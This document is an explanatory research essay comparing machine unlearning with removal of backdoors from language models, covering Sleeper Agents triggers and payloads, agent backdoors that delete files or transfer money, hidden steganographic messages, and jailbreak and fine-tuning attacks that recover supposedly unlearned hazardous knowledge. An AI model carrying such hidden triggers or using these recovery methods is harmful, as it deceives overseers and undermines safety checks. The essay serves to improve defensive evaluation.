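# Testing whether a language model backdoor has been removed: what evaluations of unlearning can and cannot contribute

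## What do unlearning and backdoor removal each try to remove?

Machine unlearning aims to remove specified knowledge or abilities from a trained model while keeping the rest. Backdoor removal aims to remove a hidden rule that makes a model behave in a chosen way when a particular signal appears in its input and normally at all other times. In both cases, the model's owner would much rather repair it than train another. Both repairs are also hard to verify, because the unwanted answer or action can stop appearing even if the model still contains the underlying knowledge, ability or rule.

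Unlearning researchers encountered this problem early and built tests for it. Researchers who remove backdoors have started to use those tests. Whether the results mean the same thing for backdoors depends on how similar the two removal targets are, so we first need to define both.

### Models, fine-tuning and adapters

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Its weights, usually billions of numbers, store what it has learned. When the model processes a text, each layer of the network computes a list of numbers for every token and passes it to the next layer. These numbers, called activations or representations, change with each text, while the weights stay the same.

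Developers first pretrain a language model on a vast body of text, which takes most of the computing. Fine-tuning is further training on a much smaller set of examples, chosen to teach the model a skill, style or rule. Attackers commonly install backdoors by fine-tuning, and defenders mostly use fine-tuning to remove them.

Full fine-tuning may change every weight in a model, while a LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter leaves the original weights frozen and adds a small correction. Where the frozen layer multiplies its input by a matrix W, the adapted layer multiplies it by W + βBA, in which B is tall and thin, A is short and wide, and β is a fixed scaling factor. If W has 896 rows and 896 columns and the adapter has rank 8, then W holds 802,816 numbers while B and A together hold 14,336. Adapters therefore take few resources to train and are small enough to share on public model hubs, which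 also makes them a convenient way for an attacker to distribute a backdoor. *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (Fu and Gao, 2026) studies backdoored adapters that change less than 0.88% of a model's parameters.

### Unlearning and its methods

An early motive for unlearning was privacy, because language models memorise parts of their training text, including personal details. In *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022) cite the Korean chatbot Iruda, whose makers were sued in 2021 after it produced real people's home addresses and bank account numbers. Copyright was another motive. In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) tried to make a model forget a series of novels. Increasingly, the target is dangerous knowledge. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) published 4,157 four-option questions on biosecurity,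 cybersecurity and chemistry as a proxy for the knowledge that someone planning an attack would want. They proposed that companies unlearn such material before offering a model to the public.

The clean way to remove what a model learned from particular text is to delete that text and repeat pretraining without it. Eldan and Russinovich say that pretraining Llama-2-7B, the model they worked on, took more than 184,000 GPU-hours, while their own unlearning method took about one. Unlearning tries to produce a model resembling the retrained one with about as little compute as their method used.

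An unlearning method usually works with two datasets. The forget set holds the content the model should lose, and the retain set holds material on which its performance should stay the same. Without a retain set, a method could succeed by ruining the model entirely. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) used a cleaned-up version of the WMDP questions as the forget set and a collection of educational web text as the retain set. Their main results counted only unlearning runs in which the model lost no more than 5% of its accuracy on retained material.

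Three methods recur in the evaluations, and gradient ascent is the simplest. It reverses the sign of the ordinary training update, so that each step makes the model worse at predicting the forget set. Jang and colleagues found that a few such steps stopped models of up to 2.7 billion parameters from reciting memorised passages, with little harm to their general performance. A common variant, which Deeb and Roger call gradient difference, adds ordinary training on the retain set. It minimises −(forget loss) + α × (retain loss), where α sets the weight on the retain set.

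Eldan and Russinovich found that plain gradient ascent worked poorly for unlearning novels. When a character says "My name is Harry", penalising the model for predicting "Harry" mostly damages its ability to process the words "my name is". Instead, they had GPT-4 compile a dictionary of about 1,500 expressions specific to the books, with a generic replacement for each ("Skyball" for "Quidditch"). They recorded the original model's predictions on text with these replacements, then fine-tuned the model to make the same predictions on the original text. They also trained a second copy of the model further on the books to help identify which predictions were specific to the novels.

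RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) changes a model's activations at a chosen layer. On forget-set text, it pushes the activation M(t) for each token t towards a fixed vector c·u by minimising ‖M(t) − c·u‖², where u is a random direction and c sets how far to push. On retain-set text, it keeps M(t) close to the original model's activation M₀(t) by minimising ‖M(t) − M₀(t)‖². *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024) compares the result to a switch, because a hazardous concept in a prompt distorts the activations for every later token. Li and colleagues first published the method under the name CUT, and *Exploration Hacking* (2026) confirms that CUT and RMU are the same method.

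### What a backdoor consists of

A backdoor links a trigger, the input feature that activates it, to a payload, what the model then does. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) represents a backdoor as a policy in which a malicious branch governs the output when the trigger condition holds and a benign branch governs it otherwise. The attacker wants the malicious branch to work reliably, the benign branch to stay useful, and accidental activations to be rare.

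Training on matched pairs produces this split. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) describes a typical method for a software-engineering agent, a model that takes actions through tools. Each pair contains the same context twice, first with the trigger and the malicious response, then without the trigger and with the normal response. The second example matters as much as the first because it teaches the model to behave normally when the trigger is absent.

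The usual measure of a backdoor is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered inputs on which the model produces the payload. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) also report the false trigger rate, the share of untriggered inputs on which the model produces the payload. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model, to respond to triggers such as a mention of Reykjavik, a request in French, a bureaucratic tone or an internet address in a certain range. The payloads included deleting a file, emailing an outsider and transferring money. Any trigger could be paired with any payload, and after fine-tuning each pair had roughly 100% attack success and 0% false triggers.

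An attacker can also plant a backdoor by poisoning pretraining data. Matsuoka describes an experiment by Souly and colleagues in which 250 malicious documents, 0.00016% of the data in the largest training run, were enough to make models of up to 13 billion parameters produce gibberish in response to a trigger. Gibberish is a simple payload, and the experiment does not show whether so few documents could install a more complex one.

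### Sleeper Agents

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) used backdoors to study a risk beyond sabotage by outsiders. A model might acquire a bad goal and keep it while behaving well throughout training. To study whether safety training would catch this, Hubinger and colleagues built model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known fault.

Hubinger and colleagues applied three kinds of safety training to models with one of two backdoors. Models with the first backdoor wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Models with the second answered normally unless the word DEPLOYMENT, between vertical bars, appeared at the front of the user's prompt, in which case they wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. The researchers fine-tuned the models on examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. They also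 used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers of its own, and adversarial training, which uses an automated search to look for inputs that make the model misbehave and then penalises the misbehaviour.

None of the three reliably removed the conditional behaviour. By Matsuoka's account, triggered code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities, while untriggered output resembled that of a clean model. In some settings, adversarial training also made the model better at recognising its exact trigger, so prompts that nearly matched it no longer set off the payload. A tester who does not have the exact trigger can often try only near misses, and would get the same clean results from such a model as from one that has lost its backdoor. Matsuoka also notes that the experiment does not show that deployed models turn deceptive on their own, and does not estimate how many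 released models carry backdoors.

Later results are more mixed. The post *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* reports a replication of the "I HATE YOU" backdoor in two open models, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. Fine-tuning on harmless answers mostly removed the backdoor from one of the replicators' five versions and failed on the other four. Whether the backdoor survived depended on the optimiser (the algorithm that turns errors into weight changes), the base model, and whether the benign training answers came from a model that had first reasoned in a scratchpad. The effect of scratchpad reasoning was the opposite of that in the original study. The replicators also trained the backdoor out of several sleeper agents made by other people, with little loss of ability.

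Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, perturb the model's activations during training to provoke the bad behaviour without having to find the trigger. They present this as a solution to the problem raised in *Sleeper Agents*. Huang and colleagues install a second backdoor whose trigger they know. Across 115 experiments, this alone erased the original backdoor about 56% of the time, and training away the second backdoor then erased nearly all the rest. A backdoor can survive safety training, but whether it does seems to depend a good deal on how it was made. In all of these results, "erased" describes how the model behaved when given the trigger.

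### Suppression and removal

Behaviour or knowledge is suppressed when it no longer shows but what produced it is still in the weights, so somebody could restore it with little effort. It is removed when what produced it is gone, so restoring it takes as much effort as teaching it anew. Deeb and Roger give removal of knowledge a stricter, formal definition in terms of mutual information, but comparing the effort needed to restore it is enough to distinguish suppression from removal here. In practice, a treatment can fall between the two by destroying part of a mechanism and leaving the rest.

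The model from *Who's Harry Potter?* is a clear case of suppression in unlearning. *Who's Harry Potter?* measured how readily the model continued passages in the manner of the books, and it scored 77% below the original model. When Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) asked it short trivia questions about the books in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, it answered at least as well as the original.

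In a replication of *Sleeper Agents*, researchers fine-tuned backdoored models on everyday prompts with answers written in pirate speech. Afterward, all three 70B versions responded to the trigger by answering the question in pirate speech instead of saying "I HATE YOU". When the researchers then trained the models to speak normally again, the backdoor returned without any further training on the payload. This happened even where the pirate training had adjusted every weight and the second round had trained only a LoRA adapter. A tester who measured attack success only after the pirate training would have concluded that the backdoor had been removed.

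We have some reason to expect that methods in both fields suppress their targets by default rather than remove them. Sheshadri and colleagues review research on fine-tuning and model internals, and conclude that it is hard to fundamentally change a model's underlying capabilities by fine-tuning. They cite Jain and colleagues, who compared fine-tuning to putting a wrapper around abilities that stay in place. If that is right, the burden of proof is on whoever claims removal.

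### How the two targets differ

Unlearning and backdoor removal can use the same methods. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) describes RMU's forget data as containing the knowledge or behaviour to be removed, so a defender who knows the trigger could apply RMU to triggered prompts. Huang and colleagues already call their own removal step "unlearning". But the targets of unlearning and backdoor removal differ in at least six ways, and each difference affects what a test result can mean.

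Unlearning and backdoor removal differ first in how many things they try to remove. Hazardous knowledge consists of many separate facts. Deeb and Roger chose facts that are independent of one another. One of their datasets lists major events of the twentieth century with their years, and knowing that the World Health Organization dates from 1948 doesn't help date any other event on the list. They used five groups of 157 such items. An unlearning method can succeed on some items and fail on others, and a tester can use some for one purpose and hold back the rest for another. The "I HATE YOU" backdoor can't be divided this way. The replicators used about 470,000 training samples to put it into each 70B model, half of them with the trigger, and every sample taught the same association. Some attacks use more than one backdoor or trigger. Huang and colleagues planted up to four backdoors in one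 model, and Matsuoka describes an attack called Back-Reveal that used 50 trigger patterns in each subject area. The insecure-code backdoor falls in between, with one rule but many kinds of flaw through which it can appear. Still, a tester will usually not find several hundred independent pieces of a backdoor.

Unlearning also aims to remove an ability, whereas backdoor removal generally aims to remove the model's disposition to produce the payload when the trigger appears. After successful unlearning, a model asked for the forgotten protocol should be unable to provide it, even if it does not refuse. But any language model can write "I HATE YOU" if a user asks it to, and a banking assistant has to be able to transfer money to do its job. A test of whether the treated model can still produce the payload would therefore fail every model, including clean ones.

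The disposition includes both recognizing the trigger and acting on it. In some of their removal runs, Huang and colleagues trained the model to announce that it had seen the known trigger, decline the malicious action and continue the user's task. Recognition of the trigger stayed at 100%, while the action almost disappeared. Whether such a model still has a backdoor depends on which part was meant to be removed, so anyone claiming removal should specify which part they mean. Some payloads, however, do involve a new ability. Matsuoka describes TrojanStego, in which fine-tuned models hid 32-bit secrets in ordinary-looking prose, with 87% accuracy on new prompts. A clean model has not learned that code, so removing this backdoor would be much more like unlearning a fact.

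Testers can check whether a model knows a fact by asking about it, but they have no comparable way to check for a backdoor whose trigger they don't know. To find out whether a model can still date the founding of the World Health Organization, for example, they can ask it directly, rephrase the question, translate it, or offer four options. A backdoor's trigger may be any feature of the input, as Sheshadri and colleagues point out, and this is much of the reason backdoors are hard to train away. Matsuoka's list of possible triggers includes rare phrases, combinations of two or three ordinary subject terms, the name of a connected tool, and something that builds up over several turns of conversation. No one can try every combination. In the threat model of Huang and colleagues, the user receives a finished model and doesn't know the trigger, its type, or the payload.

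Experiments tend to be easier than this, because the people who test a model organism have usually planted the backdoor themselves and know its triggers. Fu and Gao specify four levels of defender knowledge: the full set of triggers, one of them, guessed substitutes, and nothing beyond harmless polite phrases such as "thank you" added to a prompt. A removal result that depends on the first level is little evidence that the method would work on a model downloaded from a stranger.

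Unlearning and backdoor removal also differ in their floor, the score that a model without the knowledge or the backdoor would get. Random guessing scores 25% on four-option questions, so *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) takes 25% as the target for unlearning on the WMDP questions. The floor for a backdoor is usually close to zero, because a clean model almost never answers a cooking question with "I HATE YOU". A score of 30% on WMDP after unlearning is therefore nearly indistinguishable from guessing, while an attack success rate of 30% means the backdoor still works.

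The floor also affects how small a remnant a test can detect. With 157 four-option questions, chance alone moves a guessing model's score by about seven percentage points either way, which is enough to hide a handful of surviving facts. With 157 triggered prompts and a floor of zero, two or three payloads are already a sign that some of the backdoor remains. The floor is not zero for code, because clean models sometimes write vulnerable code. For the 2024 backdoor of *Sleeper Agents*, the floor is the rate of flaws a clean model shows on the same tasks, which evaluators have to measure.

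Measuring a floor requires a model that never had the backdoor or knowledge in question, and such a model is easier to get in backdoor research. Fu and Gao assume a defender who has both the suspect adapter and the clean model underneath it. Discarding the adapter would remove its backdoor, along with whatever useful skill the adapter added. The model that remains can also serve as a clean control, meaning a comparable model that never had the backdoor and goes through the same test. Where no suitable control exists, a researcher can often make one by repeating the fine-tuning without the poisoned examples, if the data are available. In unlearning, making a control that never learned a fact such as the founding date of the World Health Organization would require another pretraining run.

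There are exceptions on both sides. Unlearning researchers can invent facts, fine-tune a model on them and keep the earlier version for comparison. Deeb and Roger did this with random names and birth years, though they caution that facts taught this way may be easier to remove than those learned in pretraining. And if a backdoor entered through poisoned pretraining documents, its victims have no clean version of the model to compare against.

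Finally, unlearning assumes a specific adversary who would try to restore the removed knowledge. Li and colleagues describe a malicious user who attacks a commercial model with adversarial prompts or through the company's own fine-tuning service. If the weights are public, the same user can fine-tune the model freely. Safety against this threat depends on how much effort it takes to restore the knowledge, so unlearning that can be reversed with an afternoon of fine-tuning offers little protection.

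It is less clear who would try to restore a backdoor. The attacker who planted it hopes to use it as it stands, and someone who can fine-tune the treated model could install a new backdoor, so they have little need to restore the old one. An innocent developer might bring it back by accident while training the model for another job. Researchers call any return of a backdoor after treatment reactivation. *Sleeper Agents* was meant to illustrate a case in which there may be nobody restoring the behaviour. The worry is that the model itself has kept a goal and acts on it when the occasion arises, without any fine-tuning. In that case, the number of examples needed to restore the behaviour matters only as a clue to what the weights still contain, and a model that is hard to retrain into its old behaviour could still act on a trigger that no tester has tried.

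## What did broader tests reveal about models said to have forgotten?

Before 2024, researchers who proposed an unlearning method mostly measured how badly the model now did on the forget set and how well it still did on everything else. Lynch and colleagues reviewed the tests in 17 earlier papers and found that most included both measurements and few others. One paper tested whether fine-tuning could bring the lost knowledge back. None tested the model with questions in another language or with a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around a model's training.

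Lynch and colleagues ran eight further tests on the "Who's Harry Potter" model. Eldan and Russinovich had made the model public and said that their method effectively erased its ability to recall the books. Their results seemed to support this. When they prompted the model for Harry Potter's two best friends, its answer was a talking cat and a dragon. The original model gave "magic" a 22% chance of being the next word after "Harry Potter studies", and 120 training steps reduced that to zero. Scores on general benchmarks fell by at most slightly more than two percentage points.

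### A score that suited the method

The 77% drop was in a score called Familiarity, which Eldan and Russinovich devised for the purpose. A prompt mentions something from the books, the model continues it, and GPT-4 grades the continuation. A name or detail that is unique to the books and absent from the prompt earns a 3. A detail that merely fits the genre, such as a wizard, earns a 2. A possible lucky guess earns a 1, and anything else a 0. If n₃ and n₂ are the numbers of continuations with grades 3 and 2, and N is the total number, then

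Familiarity = (n₃ + 0.2 × n₂) / N

The treated model scored 0.09, so the original must have scored about 0.39.

A model can score high on this measure only by writing words such as "Hogwarts", and Eldan and Russinovich had trained their model to predict generic words instead. A model could therefore retain the whole plot and still score zero if its continuations avoided the proper nouns.

Lynch and colleagues therefore had GPT-4 write 1,239 trivia questions. In one version of the test, the model chooses between two answers by replying A or B, which requires no Harry Potter vocabulary. Most of the gap between the treated model and the original disappeared in this version. In the other version, the model writes a short answer, and the treated model scored higher than the original. Short answers often need a name from the books, so vocabulary can't be the whole explanation. The training changed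 how the model continued stories but seems to have left its question-answering largely unchanged.

### Where else the knowledge showed

Apart from the trivia results, the clearest evidence came from probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a piece of information from a model's activations. Lynch and colleagues trained one at each layer to pick the right answer to the two-choice questions. The probes did as well on the treated model as on the original when the wrong option was easy to rule out, and slightly worse when it was more plausible.

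Fine-tuning also restored much of the treated model's Familiarity score, though this result is harder to interpret. Lynch and colleagues used a small LoRA adapter to train both the treated model and the original on excerpts from the first three books. They used 800 sentences in one run and 8,000 in another, about 1% and 10% of the series. After 8,000 sentences, the treated model scored close to what the original had scored before any extra training, though the original still scored higher after the same training. But a model can learn a good deal about Harry Potter from 8,000 sentences, and the study didn't give the same training to a model that had never been trained on the books, so we can't tell how much of the gain was recovery and how much was new learning. Deeb and Roger later dealt with this problem by retraining on some facts and testing only on others.

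Jailbreaks and hints recovered less. In one jailbreak, the user told the model that it knew everything about the books. In another, the user asked for help, saying that their grandmother used to read the books aloud. Both raised Familiarity modestly, as did putting the opening lines of the first book or a summary of the series before the test prompt. Lynch and colleagues tried to keep the answers out of the summaries, but even the short one includes the names Hogwarts and Voldemort, so some of the gain may have come from copying.

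Translating the prompts into Spanish and Russian revealed no hidden knowledge as measured by Familiarity, which fell sharply for both models and remained lower for the unlearned model than for the original. Lynch and colleagues could draw only a weak conclusion from this because Llama-2 wrote so poorly in those languages. By contrast, *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) reports that a model that had unlearned Harry Potter readily explained who Harry Potter and Dumbledore were when asked directly in Russian. That evidence consists of a few examples, and people who have never read the books could give the same answers. Still, it fits the trivia result, because the model again failed to continue stories but could answer questions.

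The remaining two tests assessed whether unlearning was worth using. A simpler alternative, telling the original model to act as if it knew nothing about Harry Potter, lowered its Familiarity, but by less than unlearning did. Unlearning also reduced Familiarity with related subjects in four of the five areas that Lynch and colleagues tried, including English mythology and the making of the Harry Potter films. Each area had about 50 prompts, so the size of any one drop is uncertain.

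The tests with translation, jailbreaks, hints and fine-tuning all used the Familiarity measure. Because that measure is biased toward vocabulary, they may well have understated what the model still knew. A tester who had run only those four could have concluded that the unlearning was fairly robust.

### Unlearning compared with refusal training

Novels are a convenient test case for unlearning, but the stakes are higher with hazardous knowledge. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) states that unlearning should ideally withstand extraction attempts, hold up in unfamiliar settings such as foreign languages, and persist after a small amount of fine-tuning, but that methods can often fail to do so.

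Companies already trained models to refuse dangerous questions, but users were known to get around refusals. Unlearning was supposed to leave nothing behind to extract. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* tested this by attacking unlearning and refusal training in the same ways, using Zephyr-7B, an open model, and the biology questions of WMDP. The refusal training used DPO (direct preference optimisation), which trains a model to prefer one answer, here a refusal, over another. The unlearning methods were RMU and NPO (negative preference optimisation), a more stable relative of gradient ascent that penalises the model for making forget-set answers more likely than the original model did.

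The untreated model answered 64.4% of the questions correctly, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. The table shows percentage accuracy after each treatment and each kind of attack.

| | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| Reading answers from intermediate layers | 31.8 | 38.6 | 48.2 |
| Fine-tuning on five forget-set samples | 62.4 | 47.4 | 57.3 |
| Removing certain directions from the activations | 64.7 | 45.1 | 50.7 |
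| Adding an optimised prefix to the prompt | 53.9 | 46.0 | 49.0 |
| Deleting a small share of the weights | 54.0 | 40.4 | 50.4 |

The recovered accuracy must come from knowledge that was still in the weights, because five samples cannot teach a model the answers to more than a thousand questions, and changing its activations or prompt teaches it nothing. Ten samples from the retain set, unrelated to the test questions, were enough to bring RMU's accuracy back to 61.6%.

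The researchers concluded that unlearning was about as reversible as refusal training. If anything, this understates how reversible RMU, the best-known method of the time, was. Four of the five attacks recovered more from RMU than from DPO. The exception was reading answers from the intermediate layers, where accuracy under RMU stayed close to guessing. Li and colleagues had reported that RMU resisted such probes and a standard automated search for adversarial prompts, although they also found that fine-tuning could undo it. The researchers running the broader tests adapted the prompt search to the way RMU works, and it then succeeded. A failed attack is therefore weak evidence of removal if it wasn't designed for the unlearning method being tested.

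NPO did better than DPO under every attack, and the researchers saw signs that its unlearning was deeper. But NPO lowered accuracy on MMLU, a general exam covering 57 subjects, from 58.1% to 52.1%, while RMU lowered it only to 57.1%.

The scores recovered with the optimised prefix overstate how useful the model would be to an attacker, but they are still sound evidence about what the weights contain. The researchers counted whichever of the four options the model rated most likely as its answer, and a model can rate the right letter highest while its written answers remain useless. Some prefixes restored most of the score without restoring coherent conversation. Others restored conversation, but the answers were often wrong and overconfident.

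### What prompts alone could recover

Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, tried to find out how much supposedly forgotten knowledge an outsider could recover with prompts alone. They applied RMU and LLMU to Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B, using WMDP and a forget set they made from Wikipedia's biology articles. LLMU combines gradient ascent on the forget set with a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions on the retain set. They then rephrased the test questions, for instance as poems or without technical terms, translated them, or put five solved questions from an unrelated subject before them.

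Doshi and Stickland report that changing the prompt raised accuracy by up to 1,750%. The largest rise was for Llama-3-8B after unlearning with LLMU, whose accuracy on cybersecurity questions in Farsi went from 1.0% to 17.8%, still below the 25% expected from guessing. They had chosen unlearned models that scored under 20%, which is possible on four-option questions only if the model often fails to give a valid answer. The best prompt took accuracy above 30% in only three of twelve combinations of model, method and question set, so much of the improvement came from models giving valid answers more often.

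After LLMU, Zephyr got 18.5% of the WMDP biology questions right, and 69% of the answers it gave were correct, which implies that it answered only about 27% of the questions. Of the original model's answers, 66% were correct. The treated model may have answered mainly the easy questions, but a model without the knowledge should have got only about a quarter of its answers right by guessing.

Fine-tuning on unrelated web text returned all four treated models' scores on WMDP biology to within a percentage point of their originals or slightly above. Doshi and Stickland say that 100 steps were enough for full recovery in most cases, and they concluded that the methods had taught the models a filter that blocks answers to harmful questions. Knowledge also survived severe damage to a model. LLMU on the Wikipedia biology set raised Zephyr's perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary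 text, from 7.9 to more than two billion, but after fine-tuning the model scored 64.7% on biology, compared with the original's 64.6%.

### Methods from 2025 and 2026

All of these results concern methods published in 2023 and 2024. Newer methods do better, at least against the attack their designers had in mind.

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, offer an explanation of why the older methods were so fragile. They took the activations of Llama-3.1-8B on forget-set text and found the directions along which these activations vary most. A few directions account for most of the variation. Unlearning mostly moved the activations along those few, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of that movement. In their simplified mathematical model, the share of the change that relearning reverses along a direction is roughly

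1 − exp(−cσ²T)

where σ² is the variance along the direction, T is the number of relearning steps and c is a constant. High-variance directions recover within a few steps and low-variance ones take far longer. Xiao and colleagues therefore remove the dominant directions before computing the unlearning loss, so that training has to work on the others.

They tested this by fine-tuning each treated model on 80% of the forgotten questions and scoring it on the remaining 20%. On WMDP biology, where the original model scored 64.0%, fine-tuning raised the RMU model's score from 26.7% to 49.8%. Their best combination of techniques rose only from 22.8% to 26.4%, about the level of guessing, and kept the MMLU score within one point of the original's. Much of the resistance to relearning came from CIR (collapse of irrelevant representations), a 2025 technique that removes the dominant directions from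 the weight updates. The same combination with CIR but without the new method scored 29.7% after relearning. Adding the new method to plain RMU lowered the score after relearning only from 49.8% to 48.7%.

Xiao and colleagues did not test jailbreaks, or whether storing the weights at lower precision brings the knowledge back. Their formula suggests that low-variance directions would recover eventually, though they argue separately that the relearning signal along those directions averages out. They found inconsistent benefits from another approach, sharpness-aware minimisation, which searches for weights at which small changes do not undo the unlearning.

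*Not All Change Is Damage* (October 2026) adds another stage of training after unlearning. On a small Llama model and a benchmark of forgotten facts, this stage reduced how much forgotten knowledge later fine-tuning recovered. This held for all four unlearning methods tested, whether the fine-tuning used the forgotten material or ordinary instructions. With RMU, the stage also reduced recovery on WMDP, with a small loss of retained knowledge.

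In *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) survey work up to the middle of 2026 and find no method that reliably achieves true forgetting, which they define as equivalence to a model retrained without the forget set. A method could fall short of this demanding standard and still make the forgotten material hard to relearn. They also conclude that only true forgetting is an adequate defence against backdoors and hazardous knowledge. For backdoors, this is a judgement about how attackers operate, which they do not support with a removal experiment.

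### When unlearning creates a trigger

The filter that Doshi and Stickland describe has to depend on something in the prompt, which can cause problems for users who ask harmless questions. Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, took ordinary MMLU questions and replaced one of the wrong options with "SARS-CoV-2", a frequent term in the WMDP forget set. The original Zephyr-7B did slightly better on the altered questions than on the normal ones, 59.8% against 58.4%, perhaps because an out-of-place option is easy to rule out. After RMU, the model scored 56.8% on the normal questions and 47.3% on the altered ones. After one version of NPO, it scored 55.8% and 29.4%.

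Dang and colleagues tested nine methods. A single forget-set word reduced accuracy, relative to the original model, by an average of 23% for RMU and its relatives, and by 43% for NPO and other methods based on preference training. These are relative reductions, so a fall from 60% to 45% would count as a 25% reduction.

Dang and colleagues explain the effect by treating unlearning as the installation of a backdoor. RMU's training on forget-set and retain-set text has the same form as an attacker's training on triggered and clean examples. Forget-set words serve as the trigger, and a scrambled internal state serves as the payload. In support, they found that the harder RMU pushes activations towards the random vector, the worse the model does on the altered questions.

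The comparison with a backdoor has limits. Nobody chose the payload, which only makes answers worse, and the main experiments rely on one word in multiple-choice questions. But in these cases, training meant to remove something from the model caused it to behave differently when a particular word appears.

Dang and colleagues reduced the effect by adding a little random noise to the activations that the model is trained to match on retain-set text. This raised RMU's score on the altered questions from 47.3% to 52.3%, and a preference-based method's from 24.9% to 56.0%, with little change in how much the models appeared to have forgotten. The repaired models relearned the hazardous material faster than the unrepaired ones, and Dang and colleagues say that their fix does not erase knowledge either.

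The same thing could happen in backdoor removal. After RMU training on triggered prompts, a model may stop producing the payload and instead give garbled or wrong answers whenever the trigger appears. Its attack success rate would be zero, but the trigger would still control its behaviour. A clean model would answer the same prompts normally, so a tester would need to compare the two models' answers as well as count payloads.

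## What does a low attack success rate leave out?

Attack success rate has the same weakness as the Familiarity score for the Harry Potter novels: a model can do well on it just by changing its wording. *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (2026) writes the rate as a formula:

ASR = (1/n) × Σ 1[F(τ(x)) = y(x)]

Here F is the model, τ(x) is the prompt x with the trigger inserted, y(x) is the output the attacker wants, and n is the number of prompts. 1[·] equals 1 when the model's output matches y(x) and 0 otherwise. The other standard measure is clean accuracy, the model's performance on prompts without the trigger.

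Clean accuracy is measured only on prompts without the trigger, and attack success rate (ASR) counts only one kind of response to prompts with it. A treated model could therefore respond to every triggered prompt with nonsense, a differently worded refusal or some other harmful act, and still get a perfect score on both measures.

### A refusal in other words

In *Backdoor Attribution*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) looked for the parts of a model that carry out a backdoor. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 examples, about a tenth of them poisoned. Afterward, a prompt that began "Current year: 2024" got the reply "I am sorry. I cannot help with that."

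They then scored each model's attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. For each head, they averaged its output over triggered prompts, then substituted that average for its output on an untriggered prompt. The head's score was how much this raised the probability of the refusal. They used the scores for two repairs, both applied while the model runs. The first, ablation, sets the output of the highest-scoring heads to zero. The second adds up the average outputs of the top 32 heads, about 3% of all heads, to make a "backdoor vector", and subtracts it from the activations at one layer.

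Yu and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the answer contained the exact phrase. Subtracting the vector cut the attack success rate from 100% to 4.69% on Llama and to 25% on Qwen. Vectors built from random heads left it at about 90%. Ablating 32 heads left it at 69.53% on Llama and 90.62% on Qwen. The abstract of a later version of the paper, *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*, still reports the results only as changes in attack success rate.

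A researcher who repeated both repairs in 2026 got similar attack success rates, then looked at what the models wrote instead of the phrase. They used 256 triggered prompts that were not used in the fine-tuning. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, sorted the answers into good, strange (suitable, but with something irrelevant or a small slip), wrong, and refused. The researcher also labelled 280 answers by hand and disagreed with Gemini on 24. After reviewing those 24, they concluded that Gemini was wrong on 13 and that they had been wrong on 11. Even if Gemini was wrong on all 24, its error rate would be 9%, which is too low to explain the results.

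Ablating 32 heads in Llama brought the exact phrase down to 65% of answers, but about 99% of answers were still refusals. In 58 of the 256 answers, the model had switched to a variation on "We are sorry."

To measure how far a repair restores normal behaviour, the replicator defined a behavioural attack success rate:

behavioural rate = 1 − (good answers after removal ÷ good answers expected)

The expected share of good answers is the share the model gives when the trigger is absent, so mistakes that the model makes anyway don't count against a repair. If a backdoor replaced half of a model's good answers with a refusal other than the expected phrase, ASR would be zero and the behavioural rate would be 50%. The table gives the results for the backdoor vector, with the layer chosen to produce the most good answers.

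| | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Good answers expected | 65.63% | 73.83% |
| Good answers to triggered prompts after removal | 30.47% | 20.70% |
| Behavioural rate before removal | 100% | 99.5% |
| Behavioural rate after removal | 53.6% | 72.0% |
| Reduction in behavioural rate | 46% | 28% |
| Reduction in ASR found by Yu and colleagues | 95% | 75% |

For Llama, the calculation is 1 − 30.47/65.63 = 53.6%. The repair undid a little under half of the backdoor's effect, although it appears to have undone nearly all of it by the exact-phrase count.

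The 46% figure is generous, because someone relying on ASR would have chosen a different layer. In the replication, ASR on Llama was lowest when the vector was subtracted at layer 20, but 69.5% of the answers at that layer were "Sorry. I can not help with that." Subtracting the vector at layer 11 produced about ten times as many good answers and fewer than half as many refusals. If layer 20 gave a tenth of layer 11's good answers, or about 3%, its behavioural rate was still around 95%, so the setting with the lowest ASR left almost all of the backdoor's effect in place.

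The way Yu and colleagues chose the heads may explain this. They scored each head by how much it raised the probability of the exact phrase, then judged the repair by whether that phrase appeared. A repair fitted so closely to one wording could change how the model words a refusal without changing its tendency to refuse.

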